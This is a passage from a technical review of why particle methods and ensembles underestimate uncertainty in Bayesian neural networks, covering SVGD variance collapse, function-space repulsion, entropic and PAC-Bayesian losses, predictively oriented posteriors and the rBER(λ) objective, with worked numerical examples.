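Ba and colleagues doubt that weak repulsion is the whole cause. They compared SVGD with MMD-descent, which has the same repulsion term but averages the attraction over the target distribution instead of over the particles. MMD-descent is useless in practice, because anyone who could compute averages over the target would not need the particles. But it recovered the correct variance in the same Gaussian test, so repulsion of this strength is enough if the attraction is right.

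They find two faults in SVGD's attraction. First, a small set of particles gives a poor estimate of it. The squared error grows in proportion to d, while the error of the equivalent term in MMD-descent shrinks as 1/d. Second, SVGD reuses the same particles at every step, so the errors never average out.

In Ba and colleagues' experiments, which tracked ten particles, fixing either fault restored the variance. The first fix estimates the attraction from many more particles, and the number needed grows with the number of dimensions. The second draws fresh particles at every step and carries them through all the earlier moves, so the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Ba and colleagues consider both fixes impractical. Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues (2025) also report in *ELBOing Stein* that the second fix is itself biased.

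The two explanations are compatible because the particles settle where attraction and repulsion balance. Either stronger repulsion or more accurate attraction would make them settle further apart.

The variance also depends on the choice of kernel. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the Gaussian test in 20 dimensions. SVGD with the Gaussian kernel gave a variance of 0.35, which fell to 0.18, 0.12 and eventually 0.04 as the number of dimensions increased. With a linear kernel, which depends on the inner product of two particles, SVGD gave 1.01 in 20 dimensions. This kernel makes SVGD match the target's mean and variances, which are the only properties of a Gaussian it needs to match. The linear kernel did worse on a Gaussian with unequal variances, where the cloud of particles was still rotated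 away from the target partway through the run.

Dong and colleagues' own method uses no kernel. At each step, they train a small neural network to predict the direction in which every particle should move. Two versions of the method gave variances of 1.00 and 0.99. The drawback is having to train this additional network, whose input and output each need one entry for every weight of the original network.

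### Distant weights can compute the same function

Even particles with the right variance in weight space can give intervals that are too narrow. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 1 × max(0, 3x) + 2 × max(0, −x)

Swapping the two hidden units changes the list of weights from (1, 3, 2, −1) to (2, −1, 1, 3). The two lists are 5.8 apart, so a kernel with a bandwidth of 1 is close to zero for this pair. Yet the two networks make the same prediction at every input, so the spread of their predictions is zero. The units in a hidden layer of 50 can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

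Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that any method that applies repulsion to weights fails because the posterior has many distant peaks that correspond to the same function. Particles that each occupy a different one of these peaks may approximate the posterior over weights well, but their averaged prediction is then no better than a single network's. In their experiments, every weight-space particle method underestimated the uncertainty, and the underestimation worsened with network size until all the particles computed nearly the same function.

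This differs from variance collapse, in which the particles are close together. More particles, or a repulsive force that stays strong in high dimensions, would fix variance collapse but could still leave the particles making identical predictions.

### Repulsion between predictions

Wang and colleagues' answer, f-SVGD, treats each network's predictions as the particle. One training step works as follows:

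1. Draw a batch of training examples, and add some extra inputs from a smoothed version of the training distribution.
2. Compute each network's predictions at these inputs.
3. Apply the SVGD update to the lists of predictions, which gives the change each network's predictions should make.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, to turn that change into a change in weights.

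If distance is measured between predictions, two networks that differ only by swapped hidden units have a distance of zero, so the kernel treats them as duplicates. The repulsion also acts in far fewer dimensions, one for each input in the batch instead of one for each weight, which should ease variance collapse. However, Wang and colleagues report that these kernels do not work in practice if the update still takes place in weight space.

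They tested the method on 20 training points in two clusters, using 50 particles and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. The method's epistemic uncertainty was roughly consistent with that of HMC, the slow reference method, whereas SVGD on the weights severely underestimated the uncertainty.

f-SVGD needs a prior over functions, but the usual prior is over weights. Wang and colleagues approximate it by drawing networks from the weight prior and fitting a Gaussian to their predictions, which restricts this part of the calculation to small batches. The choice of extra inputs also matters, because the repulsion acts directly only at the inputs in the batch.

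The fourth step also has a weakness. The attraction combines gradients from all the networks, but f-SVGD converts the result into a weight update using the derivatives of only the network it is updating. In *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (2021), D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel propose converting each gradient with the derivatives of the network it came from, which they expect to be more informative.

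Repulsion can also act on features, the outputs of a hidden layer. This helps only if the members share the layers above, because otherwise swapping two hidden units reorders the features as well as the weights.

### Repulsion from an estimated density

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, drop SVGD's averaging of gradients. Each network follows its own gradient, as in an ordinary ensemble, and a separate term pushes it towards regions where the particles are sparse:

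φ(wᵢ) = ∇ ln p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇ᵢ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The last term is the gradient of the log density of the particles, estimated by placing a kernel on each one. If the estimate were exact, the particles would converge to the posterior, but the estimate becomes exact only as the number of particles goes to infinity.

The density estimate is poor when there are few particles and many weights. For equally spaced particles and the same bandwidth as before, the forces in the Gaussian example balance at a variance of about 1/d with 20 particles, compared with about 12/d for SVGD. The repulsion is stronger than in SVGD, but each particle is also pulled by its own full gradient. D'Angelo and Fortuin tested their method on a Gaussian with only two dimensions, where SVGD and two versions of their method with better density estimators fitted the target almost perfectly.

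On a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, their weight-space version missed the uncertainty between the clusters, as did plain ensembles and SVGD. When they applied the same repulsion to predictions, the result closely resembled HMC's. f-SVGD also did well on this problem, but on a two-dimensional classification problem it was overconfident away from the data, unlike their function-space method.

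With larger networks, the benefit was smaller and accuracy was slightly lower. On the CIFAR-10 image data, the function-space versions classified 84.8% to 84.9% of test images correctly, against 85.6% for a plain ensemble. Their members disagreed more on unfamiliar images relative to ordinary test images, with a ratio between 1.72 and 1.75, against 1.67 for the plain ensemble. But the two kinds of image were harder to tell apart using the entropy of the averaged predictions.

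### Turning up the repulsion

A more direct fix is to multiply the repulsion by a factor β greater than 1. In the equal-spacing calculation, this multiplies the final variance by the same factor. Twenty particles in 601 dimensions would need a β of about 52 to reach a variance of 1. The right factor depends on the posterior's shape, which nobody knows in advance for a network.

*Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kaur, 2025) starts with β above 1 and lowers it to 1 during training, because the posterior solves the equations in the limit of infinitely many particles only when β = 1. The early repulsion can send particles to peaks they would otherwise miss. But the last stage is ordinary SVGD, so given enough time the particles around each peak should contract to SVGD's usual variance.

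Kaur's results fit this view. On a two-dimensional mixture of four Gaussians, 300 particles that started from one point still missed some components when β fell steadily to 1. A variant that keeps β above 1 and follows each particle's own gradient explored the mixture better, but it may fail to converge. On CIFAR-10, ten networks trained with the falling β reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for a plain ensemble. This difference is well within the variation between runs. Kaur did not test regression intervals.

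Another way to strengthen the repulsion is to give it a separate kernel. *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* (2025) shows that the particles then do not converge to the target distribution, even with infinitely many particles.

### Projections and noise

Computing the repulsion in one dimension at a time can also keep it strong. The method in *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) projects the particles onto single directions and computes the kernel along them. It recovered the Gaussian's variance with 50, 100 and 200 particles at every number of dimensions tested, while SVGD's particles collapsed when there were few. Choosing the directions adds work. Zhuo and colleagues instead split the problem into small groups of variables that depend directly on each other. This suits targets known to have that structure, but the posterior over a network's weights generally lacks it.

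Adding random noise to each SVGD step is another remedy. *Long-time asymptotics of noisy SVGD outside the population limit* (2024) repeats Ba and colleagues' Gaussian experiment with this noise, and the variance no longer collapses. The paper also proves that the noisy particles' long-run distribution approaches the target as the number of particles grows. For plain SVGD, the same analysis does not rule out the particles ending up stacked on peaks. However, as in Wild and colleagues' Langevin ensembles, the noisy particles keep moving but may stay in one valley of the loss.

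Particle methods can also overestimate the variance. *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) introduces a method that moves particles along a path of distributions from the prior to the posterior. On high-dimensional Gaussians, this method severely overestimated the variance, while SVGD severely underestimated it. Mixing in about 20 SVGD steps as corrections made the variance estimate fairly accurate.

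Other work uses the curvature of the posterior to guide both forces. *Stein Variational Newton Neural Network Ensembles* (Flöge, Moeed and Fortuin, 2024) compares such a method with SVGD on a one-dimensional regression problem. SVGD was overconfident outside the range of the data and too uncertain within the clusters, and the curvature-based method matched the true function better. For M networks with d weights each, the full method needs memory proportional to M²d². This is about 144 million numbers for 20 networks of 601 weights, so larger networks require approximations.

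### Particles that carry a distribution

Stein mixture inference, which Rønning and colleagues developed, changes what a particle represents. Each particle, ψₘ, holds the parameters of a whole distribution over weights, typically a mean and a variance for each weight. The approximation to the posterior is the equal mixture

q(w) = (1/M) Σₘ q(w | ψₘ)

The update has the same form as SVGD's, but the attraction follows the gradient of the mixture's evidence lower bound instead of the log posterior's. The repulsion acts between the ψₘ, and a factor α sets its strength. The method becomes SVGD if each distribution shrinks to a point, and ordinary variational inference if there is only one particle.

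In the Gaussian test with 20 particles, SVGD and its annealed version, which varies the strength of the attraction during the run, both collapsed as the number of dimensions grew. Stein mixture inference with a single particle kept the variance close to 1, but this is an easy case because one particle can represent the Gaussian target exactly. With 20 particles, the method overestimated the variance because the repulsion spread out distributions that were already wide enough. Reducing α well below 1 let the distributions overlap and removed most of the excess variance.

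The one-particle result involves no repulsion, so it is at least as much evidence that exact points leave out the posterior's width as it is that the forces are weak.

Rønning and colleagues also fitted networks to one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle, using five particles for each method. When they enlarged the network from 41 weights to 10,100, SVGD's interval in the gap became much narrower, while the interval from Stein mixture inference became wider, in line with a reference method related to HMC. Their hardware could not run enough SVGD particles to close the difference.

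Each particle needs about twice as many parameters as a plain network, and training has to estimate averages over each particle's distribution. The results for networks also depend on how the particles are initialised. The paper lists using too many particles or a poorly chosen family of distributions as the main risk.

### Convergence theory in 2026

Guarantees for finite numbers of particles have improved quickly. The first general rate for SVGD in discrete steps, as it is run in practice, dates from 2024 and shrinks as 1/√(ln ln M), where M is the number of particles. *Finite-Particle Rates for…* (2026) reports that the best rate since then is 1/√M, and extends such guarantees to a regularised form of SVGD. Ignoring constants, going from 20 particles to a million reduces the older bound only from 0.95 to 0.62, but the newer one from 0.22 to 0.001.

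Both rates are for error measured by the kernel Stein discrepancy, which is zero when the particles match the target. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow*, call this a weak measure, especially in high dimensions, so it may be small even when the variance is far too low.

Chizat and colleagues study the case of infinitely many particles. Earlier work had shown that the particles converge to the target, but nobody had a rate for their final positions, only for an average over the run or its best moment. The new result applies when the particles start close to the target. The KL divergence then falls with time t at least as fast as

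t^(−γ/(s − 1))

where γ measures how smooth the target and the starting distribution are, and s how smooth the kernel is. With γ = 6, doubling the running time divides this bound by 8 if s = 3, but only by 2.8 if s = 5. Smooth kernels are slower because they blur the fine differences between the particles' distribution and the target, so the forces hardly correct them. If the target does not get smoother as dimensions are added, the guarantee also worsens exponentially with their number.

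The Gaussian kernel, the standard choice in the experiments above, is smoother than any finite s, and Chizat and colleagues conclude that it converges very slowly. They suggest using the roughest kernel that still gives stable steps, which falls off linearly at short distances instead of having a rounded peak. They tested such a kernel with 2,000 particles in two dimensions.

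## The view that the training objective penalises disagreement

The repulsion between particles works against the data term of the objective, which pulls all of them towards weights that fit the data. In standard variational inference, that term is the average of the members' losses. Futami and colleagues (2022) show that this average includes a penalty for disagreement between members, and they link the penalty to the narrow intervals. Ordinary ensembles have the same penalty, because training each member to minimise its own loss also minimises the average. On this view, the way to widen the intervals is to change the data term.

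### The error–spread identity

Take the five ensemble members that predict a failure after 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63 days, and suppose the machine fails after 66. The errors are 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 days, so the average squared error is 200/5 = 40. The mean prediction, 60, misses by 6 days, which gives a squared error of 36. The remaining 4 is the variance of the members' predictions, V. This always holds:

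(1/M) Σₘ (y − fₘ(x))² = (y − f̄(x))² + V(x)

The identity follows from writing each error as (y − f̄) − (fₘ − f̄), squaring it and averaging over the networks. This gives (y − f̄)² plus the average of (fₘ − f̄)², which is V, plus a cross term. The cross term is −2(y − f̄) times the average of fₘ − f̄, which is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The identity holds for any data and any networks.

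With Gaussian noise of variance v², each member's negative log-likelihood is its squared error divided by 2v², plus a constant. The average over members is therefore

(y − f̄)²/(2v²) + V/(2v²) + ½ ln(2πv²)

The average-loss objective thus adds a penalty of V/(2v²) at every training input and none elsewhere. With a spread V of 4 and a noise variance v² of 55, the penalty is 0.036. Away from the training inputs, training restricts the spread only through the shared weights, so members can still disagree widely in gaps between the data.

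The charge is not a mistake in itself, because the objective that defines the exact posterior contains it too. Suppose that the function is an unknown constant, the prior is very broad and there are N noisy measurements. For a Gaussian q with variance V, the parts of the objective that depend on V are

N V/(2v²) − ½ ln V

The first part is the penalty on disagreement, summed over the training points. The second comes from the entropy, which favours a broad q. The sum is lowest at V = v²/N, the correct posterior variance, which is 0.2 for 20 measurements with a noise variance of 4. An approximation made of exact points has no usable entropy term, so nothing offsets the penalty and the best V is zero. The penalty is therefore harmful only when the entropy term is missing or too weak to balance it.

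### Spread as a lower bound on excess risk

Futami and colleagues also relate V to the error that the members make beyond the unavoidable noise. Their theorem assumes that some weight setting gives the true mean function, f*. The excess risk at an input is the members' average expected squared error minus the expected squared error of f*. Applying the identity gives

excess risk = (f̄ − f*)² + V

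The first term cannot be negative, so V is a lower bound on the excess risk. The assumption concerns only the mean function, and the theorem still holds if the model has the wrong noise distribution. If no weight setting gives the right mean, the excess over the best available network can be smaller than V.

The bound holds however large the spread is, although Futami and colleagues call it consistent with the common finding that the spread underestimates epistemic uncertainty. If the true value at some input is 62 days, the five members have an excess risk of 4 + 4 = 8. If every member were ten times as far from the mean, V would be 400 and the excess risk 404. V would still be a lower bound, even though the interval would be far too wide.

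An interval for the function has the right width if V matches (f̄ − f*)² on average. An exact posterior meets this condition when the model and prior are correct, because f* then behaves like a draw from the posterior. V is then half of the average excess risk. A spread well below the excess risk can therefore be perfectly calibrated, so the theorem does not show that the spread is too small.

It does show that V must shrink as the members improve. PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds how well predictors drawn from q do on new data, gives conditions under which the excess risk falls at least as fast as ln(N)/N^a, with a between ½ and 1. Averaged over inputs and training sets, V then falls at least as fast. Futami and colleagues checked this on a noisy cubic function with Bayes by Backprop (a form of variational inference), dropout and deep ensembles. V and the excess error of the mean prediction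 both fell towards zero with more data, and their rank correlations with each other and with the test error were at least 0.97. In a second experiment, on estimating depth from photographs, V fell roughly as 1/√N. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the members' average error is, by the identity, the sum of V and the excess error of the mean prediction.

Futami and colleagues call V under squared error the "Bayesian excess risk" because they show that, if the true function were one of the members, picked at random, V would be the expected squared error of the mean prediction, not counting noise. For the five members above, V is 4. V is the epistemic uncertainty of someone who believes that q is right. Their objective rBER(λ) sets the weight on V directly.

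### The loss of the averaged prediction

Users of an ensemble usually care about its averaged prediction, but the average-loss objective scores each member separately. The entropic loss provides a range of alternatives. If ℓₘ is the loss of member m at some training point, the entropic loss there is

−(1/α) ln [(1/M) Σₘ exp(−α ℓₘ)]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average loss, and as α grows it approaches the loss of the best member. With log loss and α = 1, it is the log loss of the averaged predictive distribution. For any positive α it is at most the average loss, by Jensen's inequality, with equality only if all members have the same loss.

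Suppose the noise variance is 4. One set of three members predicts 9, 10 and 11, and another predicts 7, 10 and 13. Both have a mean of 10, but V is 0.67 for the narrow set and 6 for the wide one. Leaving out the constant that all the losses share, the two objectives give:

| Target | Set | Average loss | Entropic loss (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | narrow | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| 10 | wide | 0.750 | 0.598 |
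| 14 | narrow | 2.083 | 1.784 |
| 14 | wide | 2.750 | 1.079 |

The wide set's average loss is 0.667 higher than the narrow set's at both targets, because the penalty on V does not depend on the target. The wide set's entropic loss is also higher when the target is 10, but it is lower when the target is 14, because one of the wide set's members predicted 13.

For small spreads, there is a simple formula for when the preference changes. The entropic loss is then approximately the average loss minus α/2 times the variance of the members' losses. Let r = y − f̄ be the error of the mean prediction. Moving a member's prediction by a small amount δ changes its loss by about −rδ/v², so the variance of the losses is about r²V/v⁴. This gives

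entropic loss ≈ r²/(2v²) + (V/(2v²)) (1 − αr²/v²)

With α = 1, spread increases the entropic loss where the error of the mean prediction is smaller than the noise standard deviation, and decreases it where the error is larger. In the example, that standard deviation is 2 and the errors are 0 and 4. For the narrow set and a target of 14, the formula gives 1.75, close to the exact 1.784. The wide set is too spread out for the formula to be accurate, and it gives −0.25 instead of 1.079.

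If the mean prediction and the noise variance are right, r² equals v² on average over the data, so the penalties and rewards for disagreement at α = 1 cancel to first order. The rewards are larger if v² is too small or the mean prediction is systematically off. But an overfitted network has small errors on its training data, so the objective still penalises disagreement, even if the network predicts new targets badly.

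### What the extra spread stands for

How much spread the entropic loss favours is easiest to see with very many members whose predictions follow a Gaussian. The averaged prediction is then a Gaussian with variance v² + V. Let s² be the mean squared error of the mean prediction on the training data. With α = 1, the loss is lowest when

V = s² − v²

or zero if s² is smaller than v². If the model assumes a noise variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 13, the best spread is 9. If the mean squared error is 4, the best spread is zero, even with very few training examples.

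By itself, then, the entropic loss increases disagreement to make up for errors that v² does not account for. This widens prediction intervals that were too narrow because the model understated the noise, but the uncertainty due to limited data still has to come from the entropy term or from repulsion. If the network learns v², training can raise v² instead of the spread.

In an example from Masegosa, a linear model assumed less noise than the data contained. The standard posterior concentrated around the best single line. A posterior trained with one of Masegosa's objectives, described below, compensated for the missing noise by giving the intercept a high variance, which brought the noise level of the averaged prediction closer to that of the data. This improved the intervals for new observations, but the width of the intercept's posterior no longer showed how well the data determined the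 intercept.

### An argument from an upper bound

Futami and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the charge in a different way. For α = 1 and Gaussian noise, they show that the expected entropic loss is at most the average over the data of

r²/v² + V/v² − I

plus a constant. I is the mutual information between the weights and the target, which measures how much the members' predictive distributions differ. Because the bound subtracts I, they conclude that the entropic loss has a smaller charge for spread. They use this to explain why methods trained with such losses show more epistemic uncertainty. One of these methods is α-divergence dropout, which treats several passes through a network with dropout as the members and applies the entropic loss to them.

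A smaller penalty on disagreement in an upper bound does not show that the loss itself penalises disagreement less. The bound is also loose, because I is at most V/(2v²). Constants aside, the bound is therefore never below the average loss, which is already an upper bound on the entropic loss. The expansion for small V is stronger evidence because it approximates the entropic loss directly. It also shows that the penalty can become a reward, which the bound cannot show.

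### Second-order corrections

Before the 2022 paper, two groups of objectives had already added a reward for disagreement to the average loss. Both start from the gap between the average loss and the loss of the averaged prediction. According to Masegosa, q collapses to a single network because the average loss is linear in q, so moving probability from a worse weight setting to the best one always lowers it. The best single network also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction only if no average of networks predicts better.

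Masegosa recovers part of the gap with a second-order version of Jensen's inequality. Let pₘ be the probability density that member m gives to the observed target, p̄ the average of these densities and p_max the largest. Then

loss of the averaged prediction ≤ average loss − (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)² / (2 p_max²)

Training with the PAC²_E objective minimises the right-hand side over the training data, together with the KL term. The last term of the right-hand side lowers the objective when members give different densities to the target. Masegosa's theorem defines p_max as the largest density over all possible weight settings, but for a given ensemble the bound still holds, and is tighter, if p_max is the largest density among its members.

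In their 2021 paper, Futami and colleagues replace the variance of the densities with a weighted variance of the losses. With ℓ̄ as the average loss and ℓ_min as the smallest loss among the members, their objective, VAR, minimises

ℓ̄ − (1/M) Σₘ cₘ (ℓₘ − ℓ̄)² / 4

with weights cₘ = exp(2ℓ_min − ℓₘ − ℓ̄), again together with the KL term. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and a member with a very high loss gets almost no weight. This limits the reward for making one member's predictions terrible.

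For small spreads, PAC²_E subtracts half the variance of the losses, as the entropic loss does with α = 1. VAR subtracts a quarter, as the entropic loss does with α = ½, so its reward for spread exceeds its penalty only where the error is more than about 1.4 noise standard deviations. This fits the 2021 paper's one-dimensional regression test, in which PAC²_E was the objective that gave too large a spread. VAR's uncertainty in that test was very similar to f-SVGD's. Futami and colleagues suggest that rewarding variance in the predicted densities makes each member fit the data less well.

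For large spreads, both corrections are much weaker than the entropic loss. With a target of 14 in the earlier example, PAC²_E gives 2.02 for the narrow set and 2.65 for the wide one, and VAR gives 2.05 and 2.71. Both still favour the narrow set, whereas the entropic loss favours the wide one. This happens because the corrections are bounded, while the penalty V/(2v²) is not. The densities lie between 0 and p_max, so their variance is at most p_max²/4 and the PAC²_E correction is at most 0.125 per training point. VAR's correction is at most about 0.135. Masegosa also derives a tighter correction with a higher limit, but it too favours the narrow set here, with 1.93 against 2.42.

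These limits apply only at the training inputs. Between those inputs, the objective neither penalises nor rewards disagreement, so the members can differ by much more.

### Repulsion from differences in loss

The variance of the losses also connects these objectives to the forces between particles. Futami and colleagues rewrite the variance as a sum over pairs of members, since

(1/M) Σₘ (ℓₘ − ℓ̄)² = (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)²

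They then replace the separate weights with a single factor, 1/h², which is small enough to keep the inequality valid, and define a kernel on the losses:

Gᵢⱼ = exp(−(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)² / (8h²))

The kernel equals 1 when two members have the same loss. Applying Jensen's inequality again gives a weaker bound:

loss of the averaged prediction ≤ ℓ̄ + (1/M) Σᵢ ln [(1/M) Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ]

The logarithms are zero when all losses are equal and negative otherwise, so the second term rewards differences between the losses. Futami and colleagues differentiate this term, treating h as constant. The result has the same form as the repulsion in w-SGLD, a method that pushes particles away from regions where a kernel estimate of their density is high. The only difference is that the kernel compares losses instead of weights or predictions.

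Two other known repulsion terms follow from similar steps. One bound contains the logarithm of the determinant of a kernel matrix, and its gradient gives the repulsion term in GFSF, a particle method that uses the inverse of that matrix. A related bound gives the objective of determinantal point processes, which score a set of members by how different they are. Futami and colleagues were unable to derive SVGD this way, because SVGD also averages the members' log-posterior gradients through the kernel, and they leave that case open.

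The derivation gives a reason for repulsion even with finitely many particles, because repulsion can tighten a bound on the error of the averaged prediction. However, members with different predictions can have the same loss. If the target is 10, members that predict 9 and 11 have equal losses, so a kernel on predictions pushes them apart but a kernel on losses does not. Futami and colleagues show that, for regression, the gradient of their kernel contains the usual repulsion between predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the losses, plus a correction. The bound supports the existing methods only as far as this factor and the correction can be ignored.

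### Posteriors that target prediction

The objectives so far reward disagreement to approximate the loss of the averaged prediction. More recent work optimises that loss directly and treats the result as a new kind of posterior, because the standard posterior becomes narrow even when no setting of the model fits. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, illustrate this by fitting a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve. As the data grow from 15 to 50 to 250 points, the posterior's 95% band tightens around a line that is wrong almost everywhere. The band excludes most of the true curve, so it is too narrow even for the function alone, without noise.

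McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, define the posterior as the distribution q that minimises

(λ/N) Σₙ S(P_q, yₙ) + KL(q ‖ prior)

P_q is the model's predictive distribution averaged over q, and λ sets the weight on the data. S is a scoring rule that measures how well a predictive distribution matches the outcome. With the log loss as the score and λ = N, the first term is the entropic loss with α = 1, summed over the data. The standard posterior minimises the same expression, except that the first term averages the individual models' scores over q instead of scoring their averaged distribution.

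The two posteriors differ most when an average of models predicts better than any single model. In one of the paper's regression examples, a coefficient is randomly 2 or −2 for each observation, while the model assumes one fixed value. A standard posterior with Gaussian noise would settle near 0, which is wrong for every observation. The predictively oriented posterior recovers an equal mixture of 2 and −2, which reproduces the data.

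McLatchie and colleagues prove that this holds generally, under conditions on the score and the prior. If some average of models beats every single model, the new posterior predicts strictly better than the standard one once there are enough data, and it does not collapse to a point. If a single model is exactly right, the difference in predictive accuracy shrinks to zero at a typical rate of ln(N)/√N.

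They also prove a coverage guarantee for the log loss. If some average of models matches the true distribution exactly, a region to which the averaged prediction gives 95% probability contains a new observation with a probability that approaches 95% as the data grow. If no average matches, the predictions are generally not calibrated, although their experiments suggest that coverage is about right when the remaining mismatch is small. The guarantee applies to intervals for new observations, not to intervals for the function itself.

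The unknown constant from earlier shows why this matters. Keep q Gaussian and the prior broad, use the log loss with λ = N, and suppose that the model is right, with a mean squared error equal to v². The parts of the new objective that depend on V are lowest at

V = v²/(√N − 1)

instead of v²/N. The effect for a noise variance of 4 is:

| Measurements | V, standard | V, predictive | Total variance, standard | Total variance, predictive |
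|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 4.20 | 5.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 4.002 | 4.091 |

With 2,000 measurements, the prediction interval is almost the same under both, but the interval for the constant itself is nearly seven times as wide as it should be. A posterior that targets prediction can therefore make the interval for the function far too wide instead of too narrow, and tests on noisy targets would hardly detect the error.

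### Changing the pull in SVGD

Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, show that particle methods can compute the new posterior with little extra work, which in SVGD means changing one line of code. The two data terms differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average over q, so the gradient for each member and training point gains a weight equal to the member's density at the target divided by the average density across members.

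The weights change which members respond to a target. Here is the wide set from before, with a target of 14. Each member's pull is the rate at which its log-likelihood rises as its prediction moves towards the target.

| Prediction | Pull, average loss | Weight | Pull, averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 2.60 | 0.65 |

Under the average loss, the member furthest from the target adjusts most, which draws the predictions together. With the new weights, the closest member adjusts most and the furthest hardly moves, so members can specialise in different parts of the data.

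The KL term is still necessary. Liu and colleagues note that without it the best q consists of separate points, as in an ensemble. Unlike under the average loss, these points need not coincide, but they do not represent the uncertainty around each one. The method spreads the particles with the same repulsion as SVGD, which still weakens as the number of weights grows. Liu and colleagues prove that the particles approach a solution as their number and the running time increase, but the proof's conditions exclude even linear regression with unbounded predictions.

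They use the new posterior mainly to test the model. If the model is right, its predictions should agree with those of the standard posterior once there are enough data, so a large difference suggests that the model is wrong. To judge whether a difference is large, they simulate data sets from the fitted model and compute the same difference for each. This required too much computation for their seismic application, which reconstructs wave speeds underground from the travel times of waves. Comparing the two posteriors visually still distinguished a correct model from one that had the sensors in the wrong places.

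### Keeping the standard posterior in the objective

Predictive variational inference, which Lai and Yao proposed in 2024, searches a limited family of distributions for one that predicts well, and it can keep the result close to the standard posterior instead of the prior. In the version that Kock, Sisson and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models*, use, training maximises

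Σₙ ln q(yₙ | xₙ) − β KL(q ‖ posterior)

where q(yₙ | xₙ) is the averaged predictive density and β is a tuning parameter. For very large β, this becomes ordinary variational inference. The second term is equivalent to β times the evidence lower bound, so it brings back β times the average loss and its charge for spread. For small spreads, the combined charge is

(V/(2v²)) (1 + β − r²/v²)

With β = 1, the method rewards spread only where the error exceeds about 1.4 noise standard deviations, the same point as for VAR.

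Kock and colleagues take q to be a mixture of Gaussians over the coefficients of a regression model. For linear regression, the averaged prediction at an input x is then also a mixture of Gaussians. The component with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ contributes a Gaussian with mean xᵀμₖ and variance xᵀΣₖx + v². A mixture of several regression lines, each with noise that varies with the input, gives exactly the same prediction, so the spread of the coefficients has become part of a more flexible noise model.

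Kock and colleagues use this to diagnose models. They let q depend on the input at which the prediction is made, and how q changes across inputs shows where the coefficients would have to vary for the model to predict better. In their method, a large spread can mean that no single set of coefficients describes all the data, in which case more measurements of the same kind will not reduce the spread.

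## Setting the weight on disagreement directly

The entropic loss and related losses change the penalty on disagreement indirectly, by an amount that depends on the size of the errors. Futami and colleagues (2022) instead multiply the penalty by a number, λ, that the user chooses.

### The terms of rBER(λ)

Their objective, the regularised Bayesian excess risk, is

rBER(λ) = (1/N) Σₙ [ (yₙ − f̄(xₙ))² + λ V(xₙ) ] / (2v²) + ½ ln(2πv²) + (1/N) KL(q ‖ prior)

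The first term in the brackets is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the penalty for spread at the same training input. Dividing by 2v² puts both on the scale of the Gaussian log loss. The logarithm comes from the same Gaussian and stops training from lowering the loss just by raising v. The KL term keeps q near the prior and matters less as N grows.

With λ = 1, the bracket equals the members' average squared error by the error–spread identity, so rBER(1) is standard variational inference. With λ = 0, the data term depends only on the mean prediction, so it does not penalise spread at the training inputs. Futami and colleagues define the objective for 0 < λ ≤ 1 but also test λ = 0.

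With a negative λ, the objective could fall without limit as the networks' predictions spread apart. Suppose two networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no output bias predict g(x) and −g(x). Their mean is zero however large g is. Doubling every weight multiplies g by 4 and V by 16, but multiplies the usual penalty on large weights only by 4, so repeated doubling keeps lowering the objective.

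In the earlier example of an unknown constant with a very broad prior, a q with a width of its own minimises the objective at V = v²/(λN), the spread that λN measurements would justify, instead of at v²/N. The same holds in linear regression with a Gaussian prior, where rBER gives the exact posterior's mean but the covariance of a posterior in which each example counts only λ times. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.05, the spread is right for 50 examples, and with a broad prior the interval for the function is about 4.5 times too wide. A λ below 1 therefore makes sense only to correct for a wrong model or for an approximation that loses spread in some other way, as a set of exact points does.

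### Training the particles

The particle version follows the scheme of Futami and colleagues' 2021 paper, which uses the gradient of a generalisation bound as the direction in which to move the particles:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute all M predictions at each input, with their mean and spread.
2. Compute rBER(λ), using the M current weight settings as q. The KL term contributes weight decay in practice.
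3. Take one gradient step on the weights of all M networks together, and on v.
4. Repeat for a set number of passes through the data.
5. Train with several values of λ and choose between them by cross-validation.

There is no kernel and no separate repulsion. The members affect each other only through their mean. At a training point with target y, gradient descent pushes the prediction of member m in proportion to

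(y − f̄) + λ (f̄ − fₘ)

The first part corrects the error of the mean and is the same for every member. The second pulls each member towards the mean. For the five forecasts from before and a machine that fails after 66 days, the pushes are:

| Prediction | λ = 1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 9 | 6.15 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 59 | 7 | 6.05 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 | 6.0 |
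| 61 | 5 | 5.95 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 63 | 3 | 5.85 | 6 | 7.5 |

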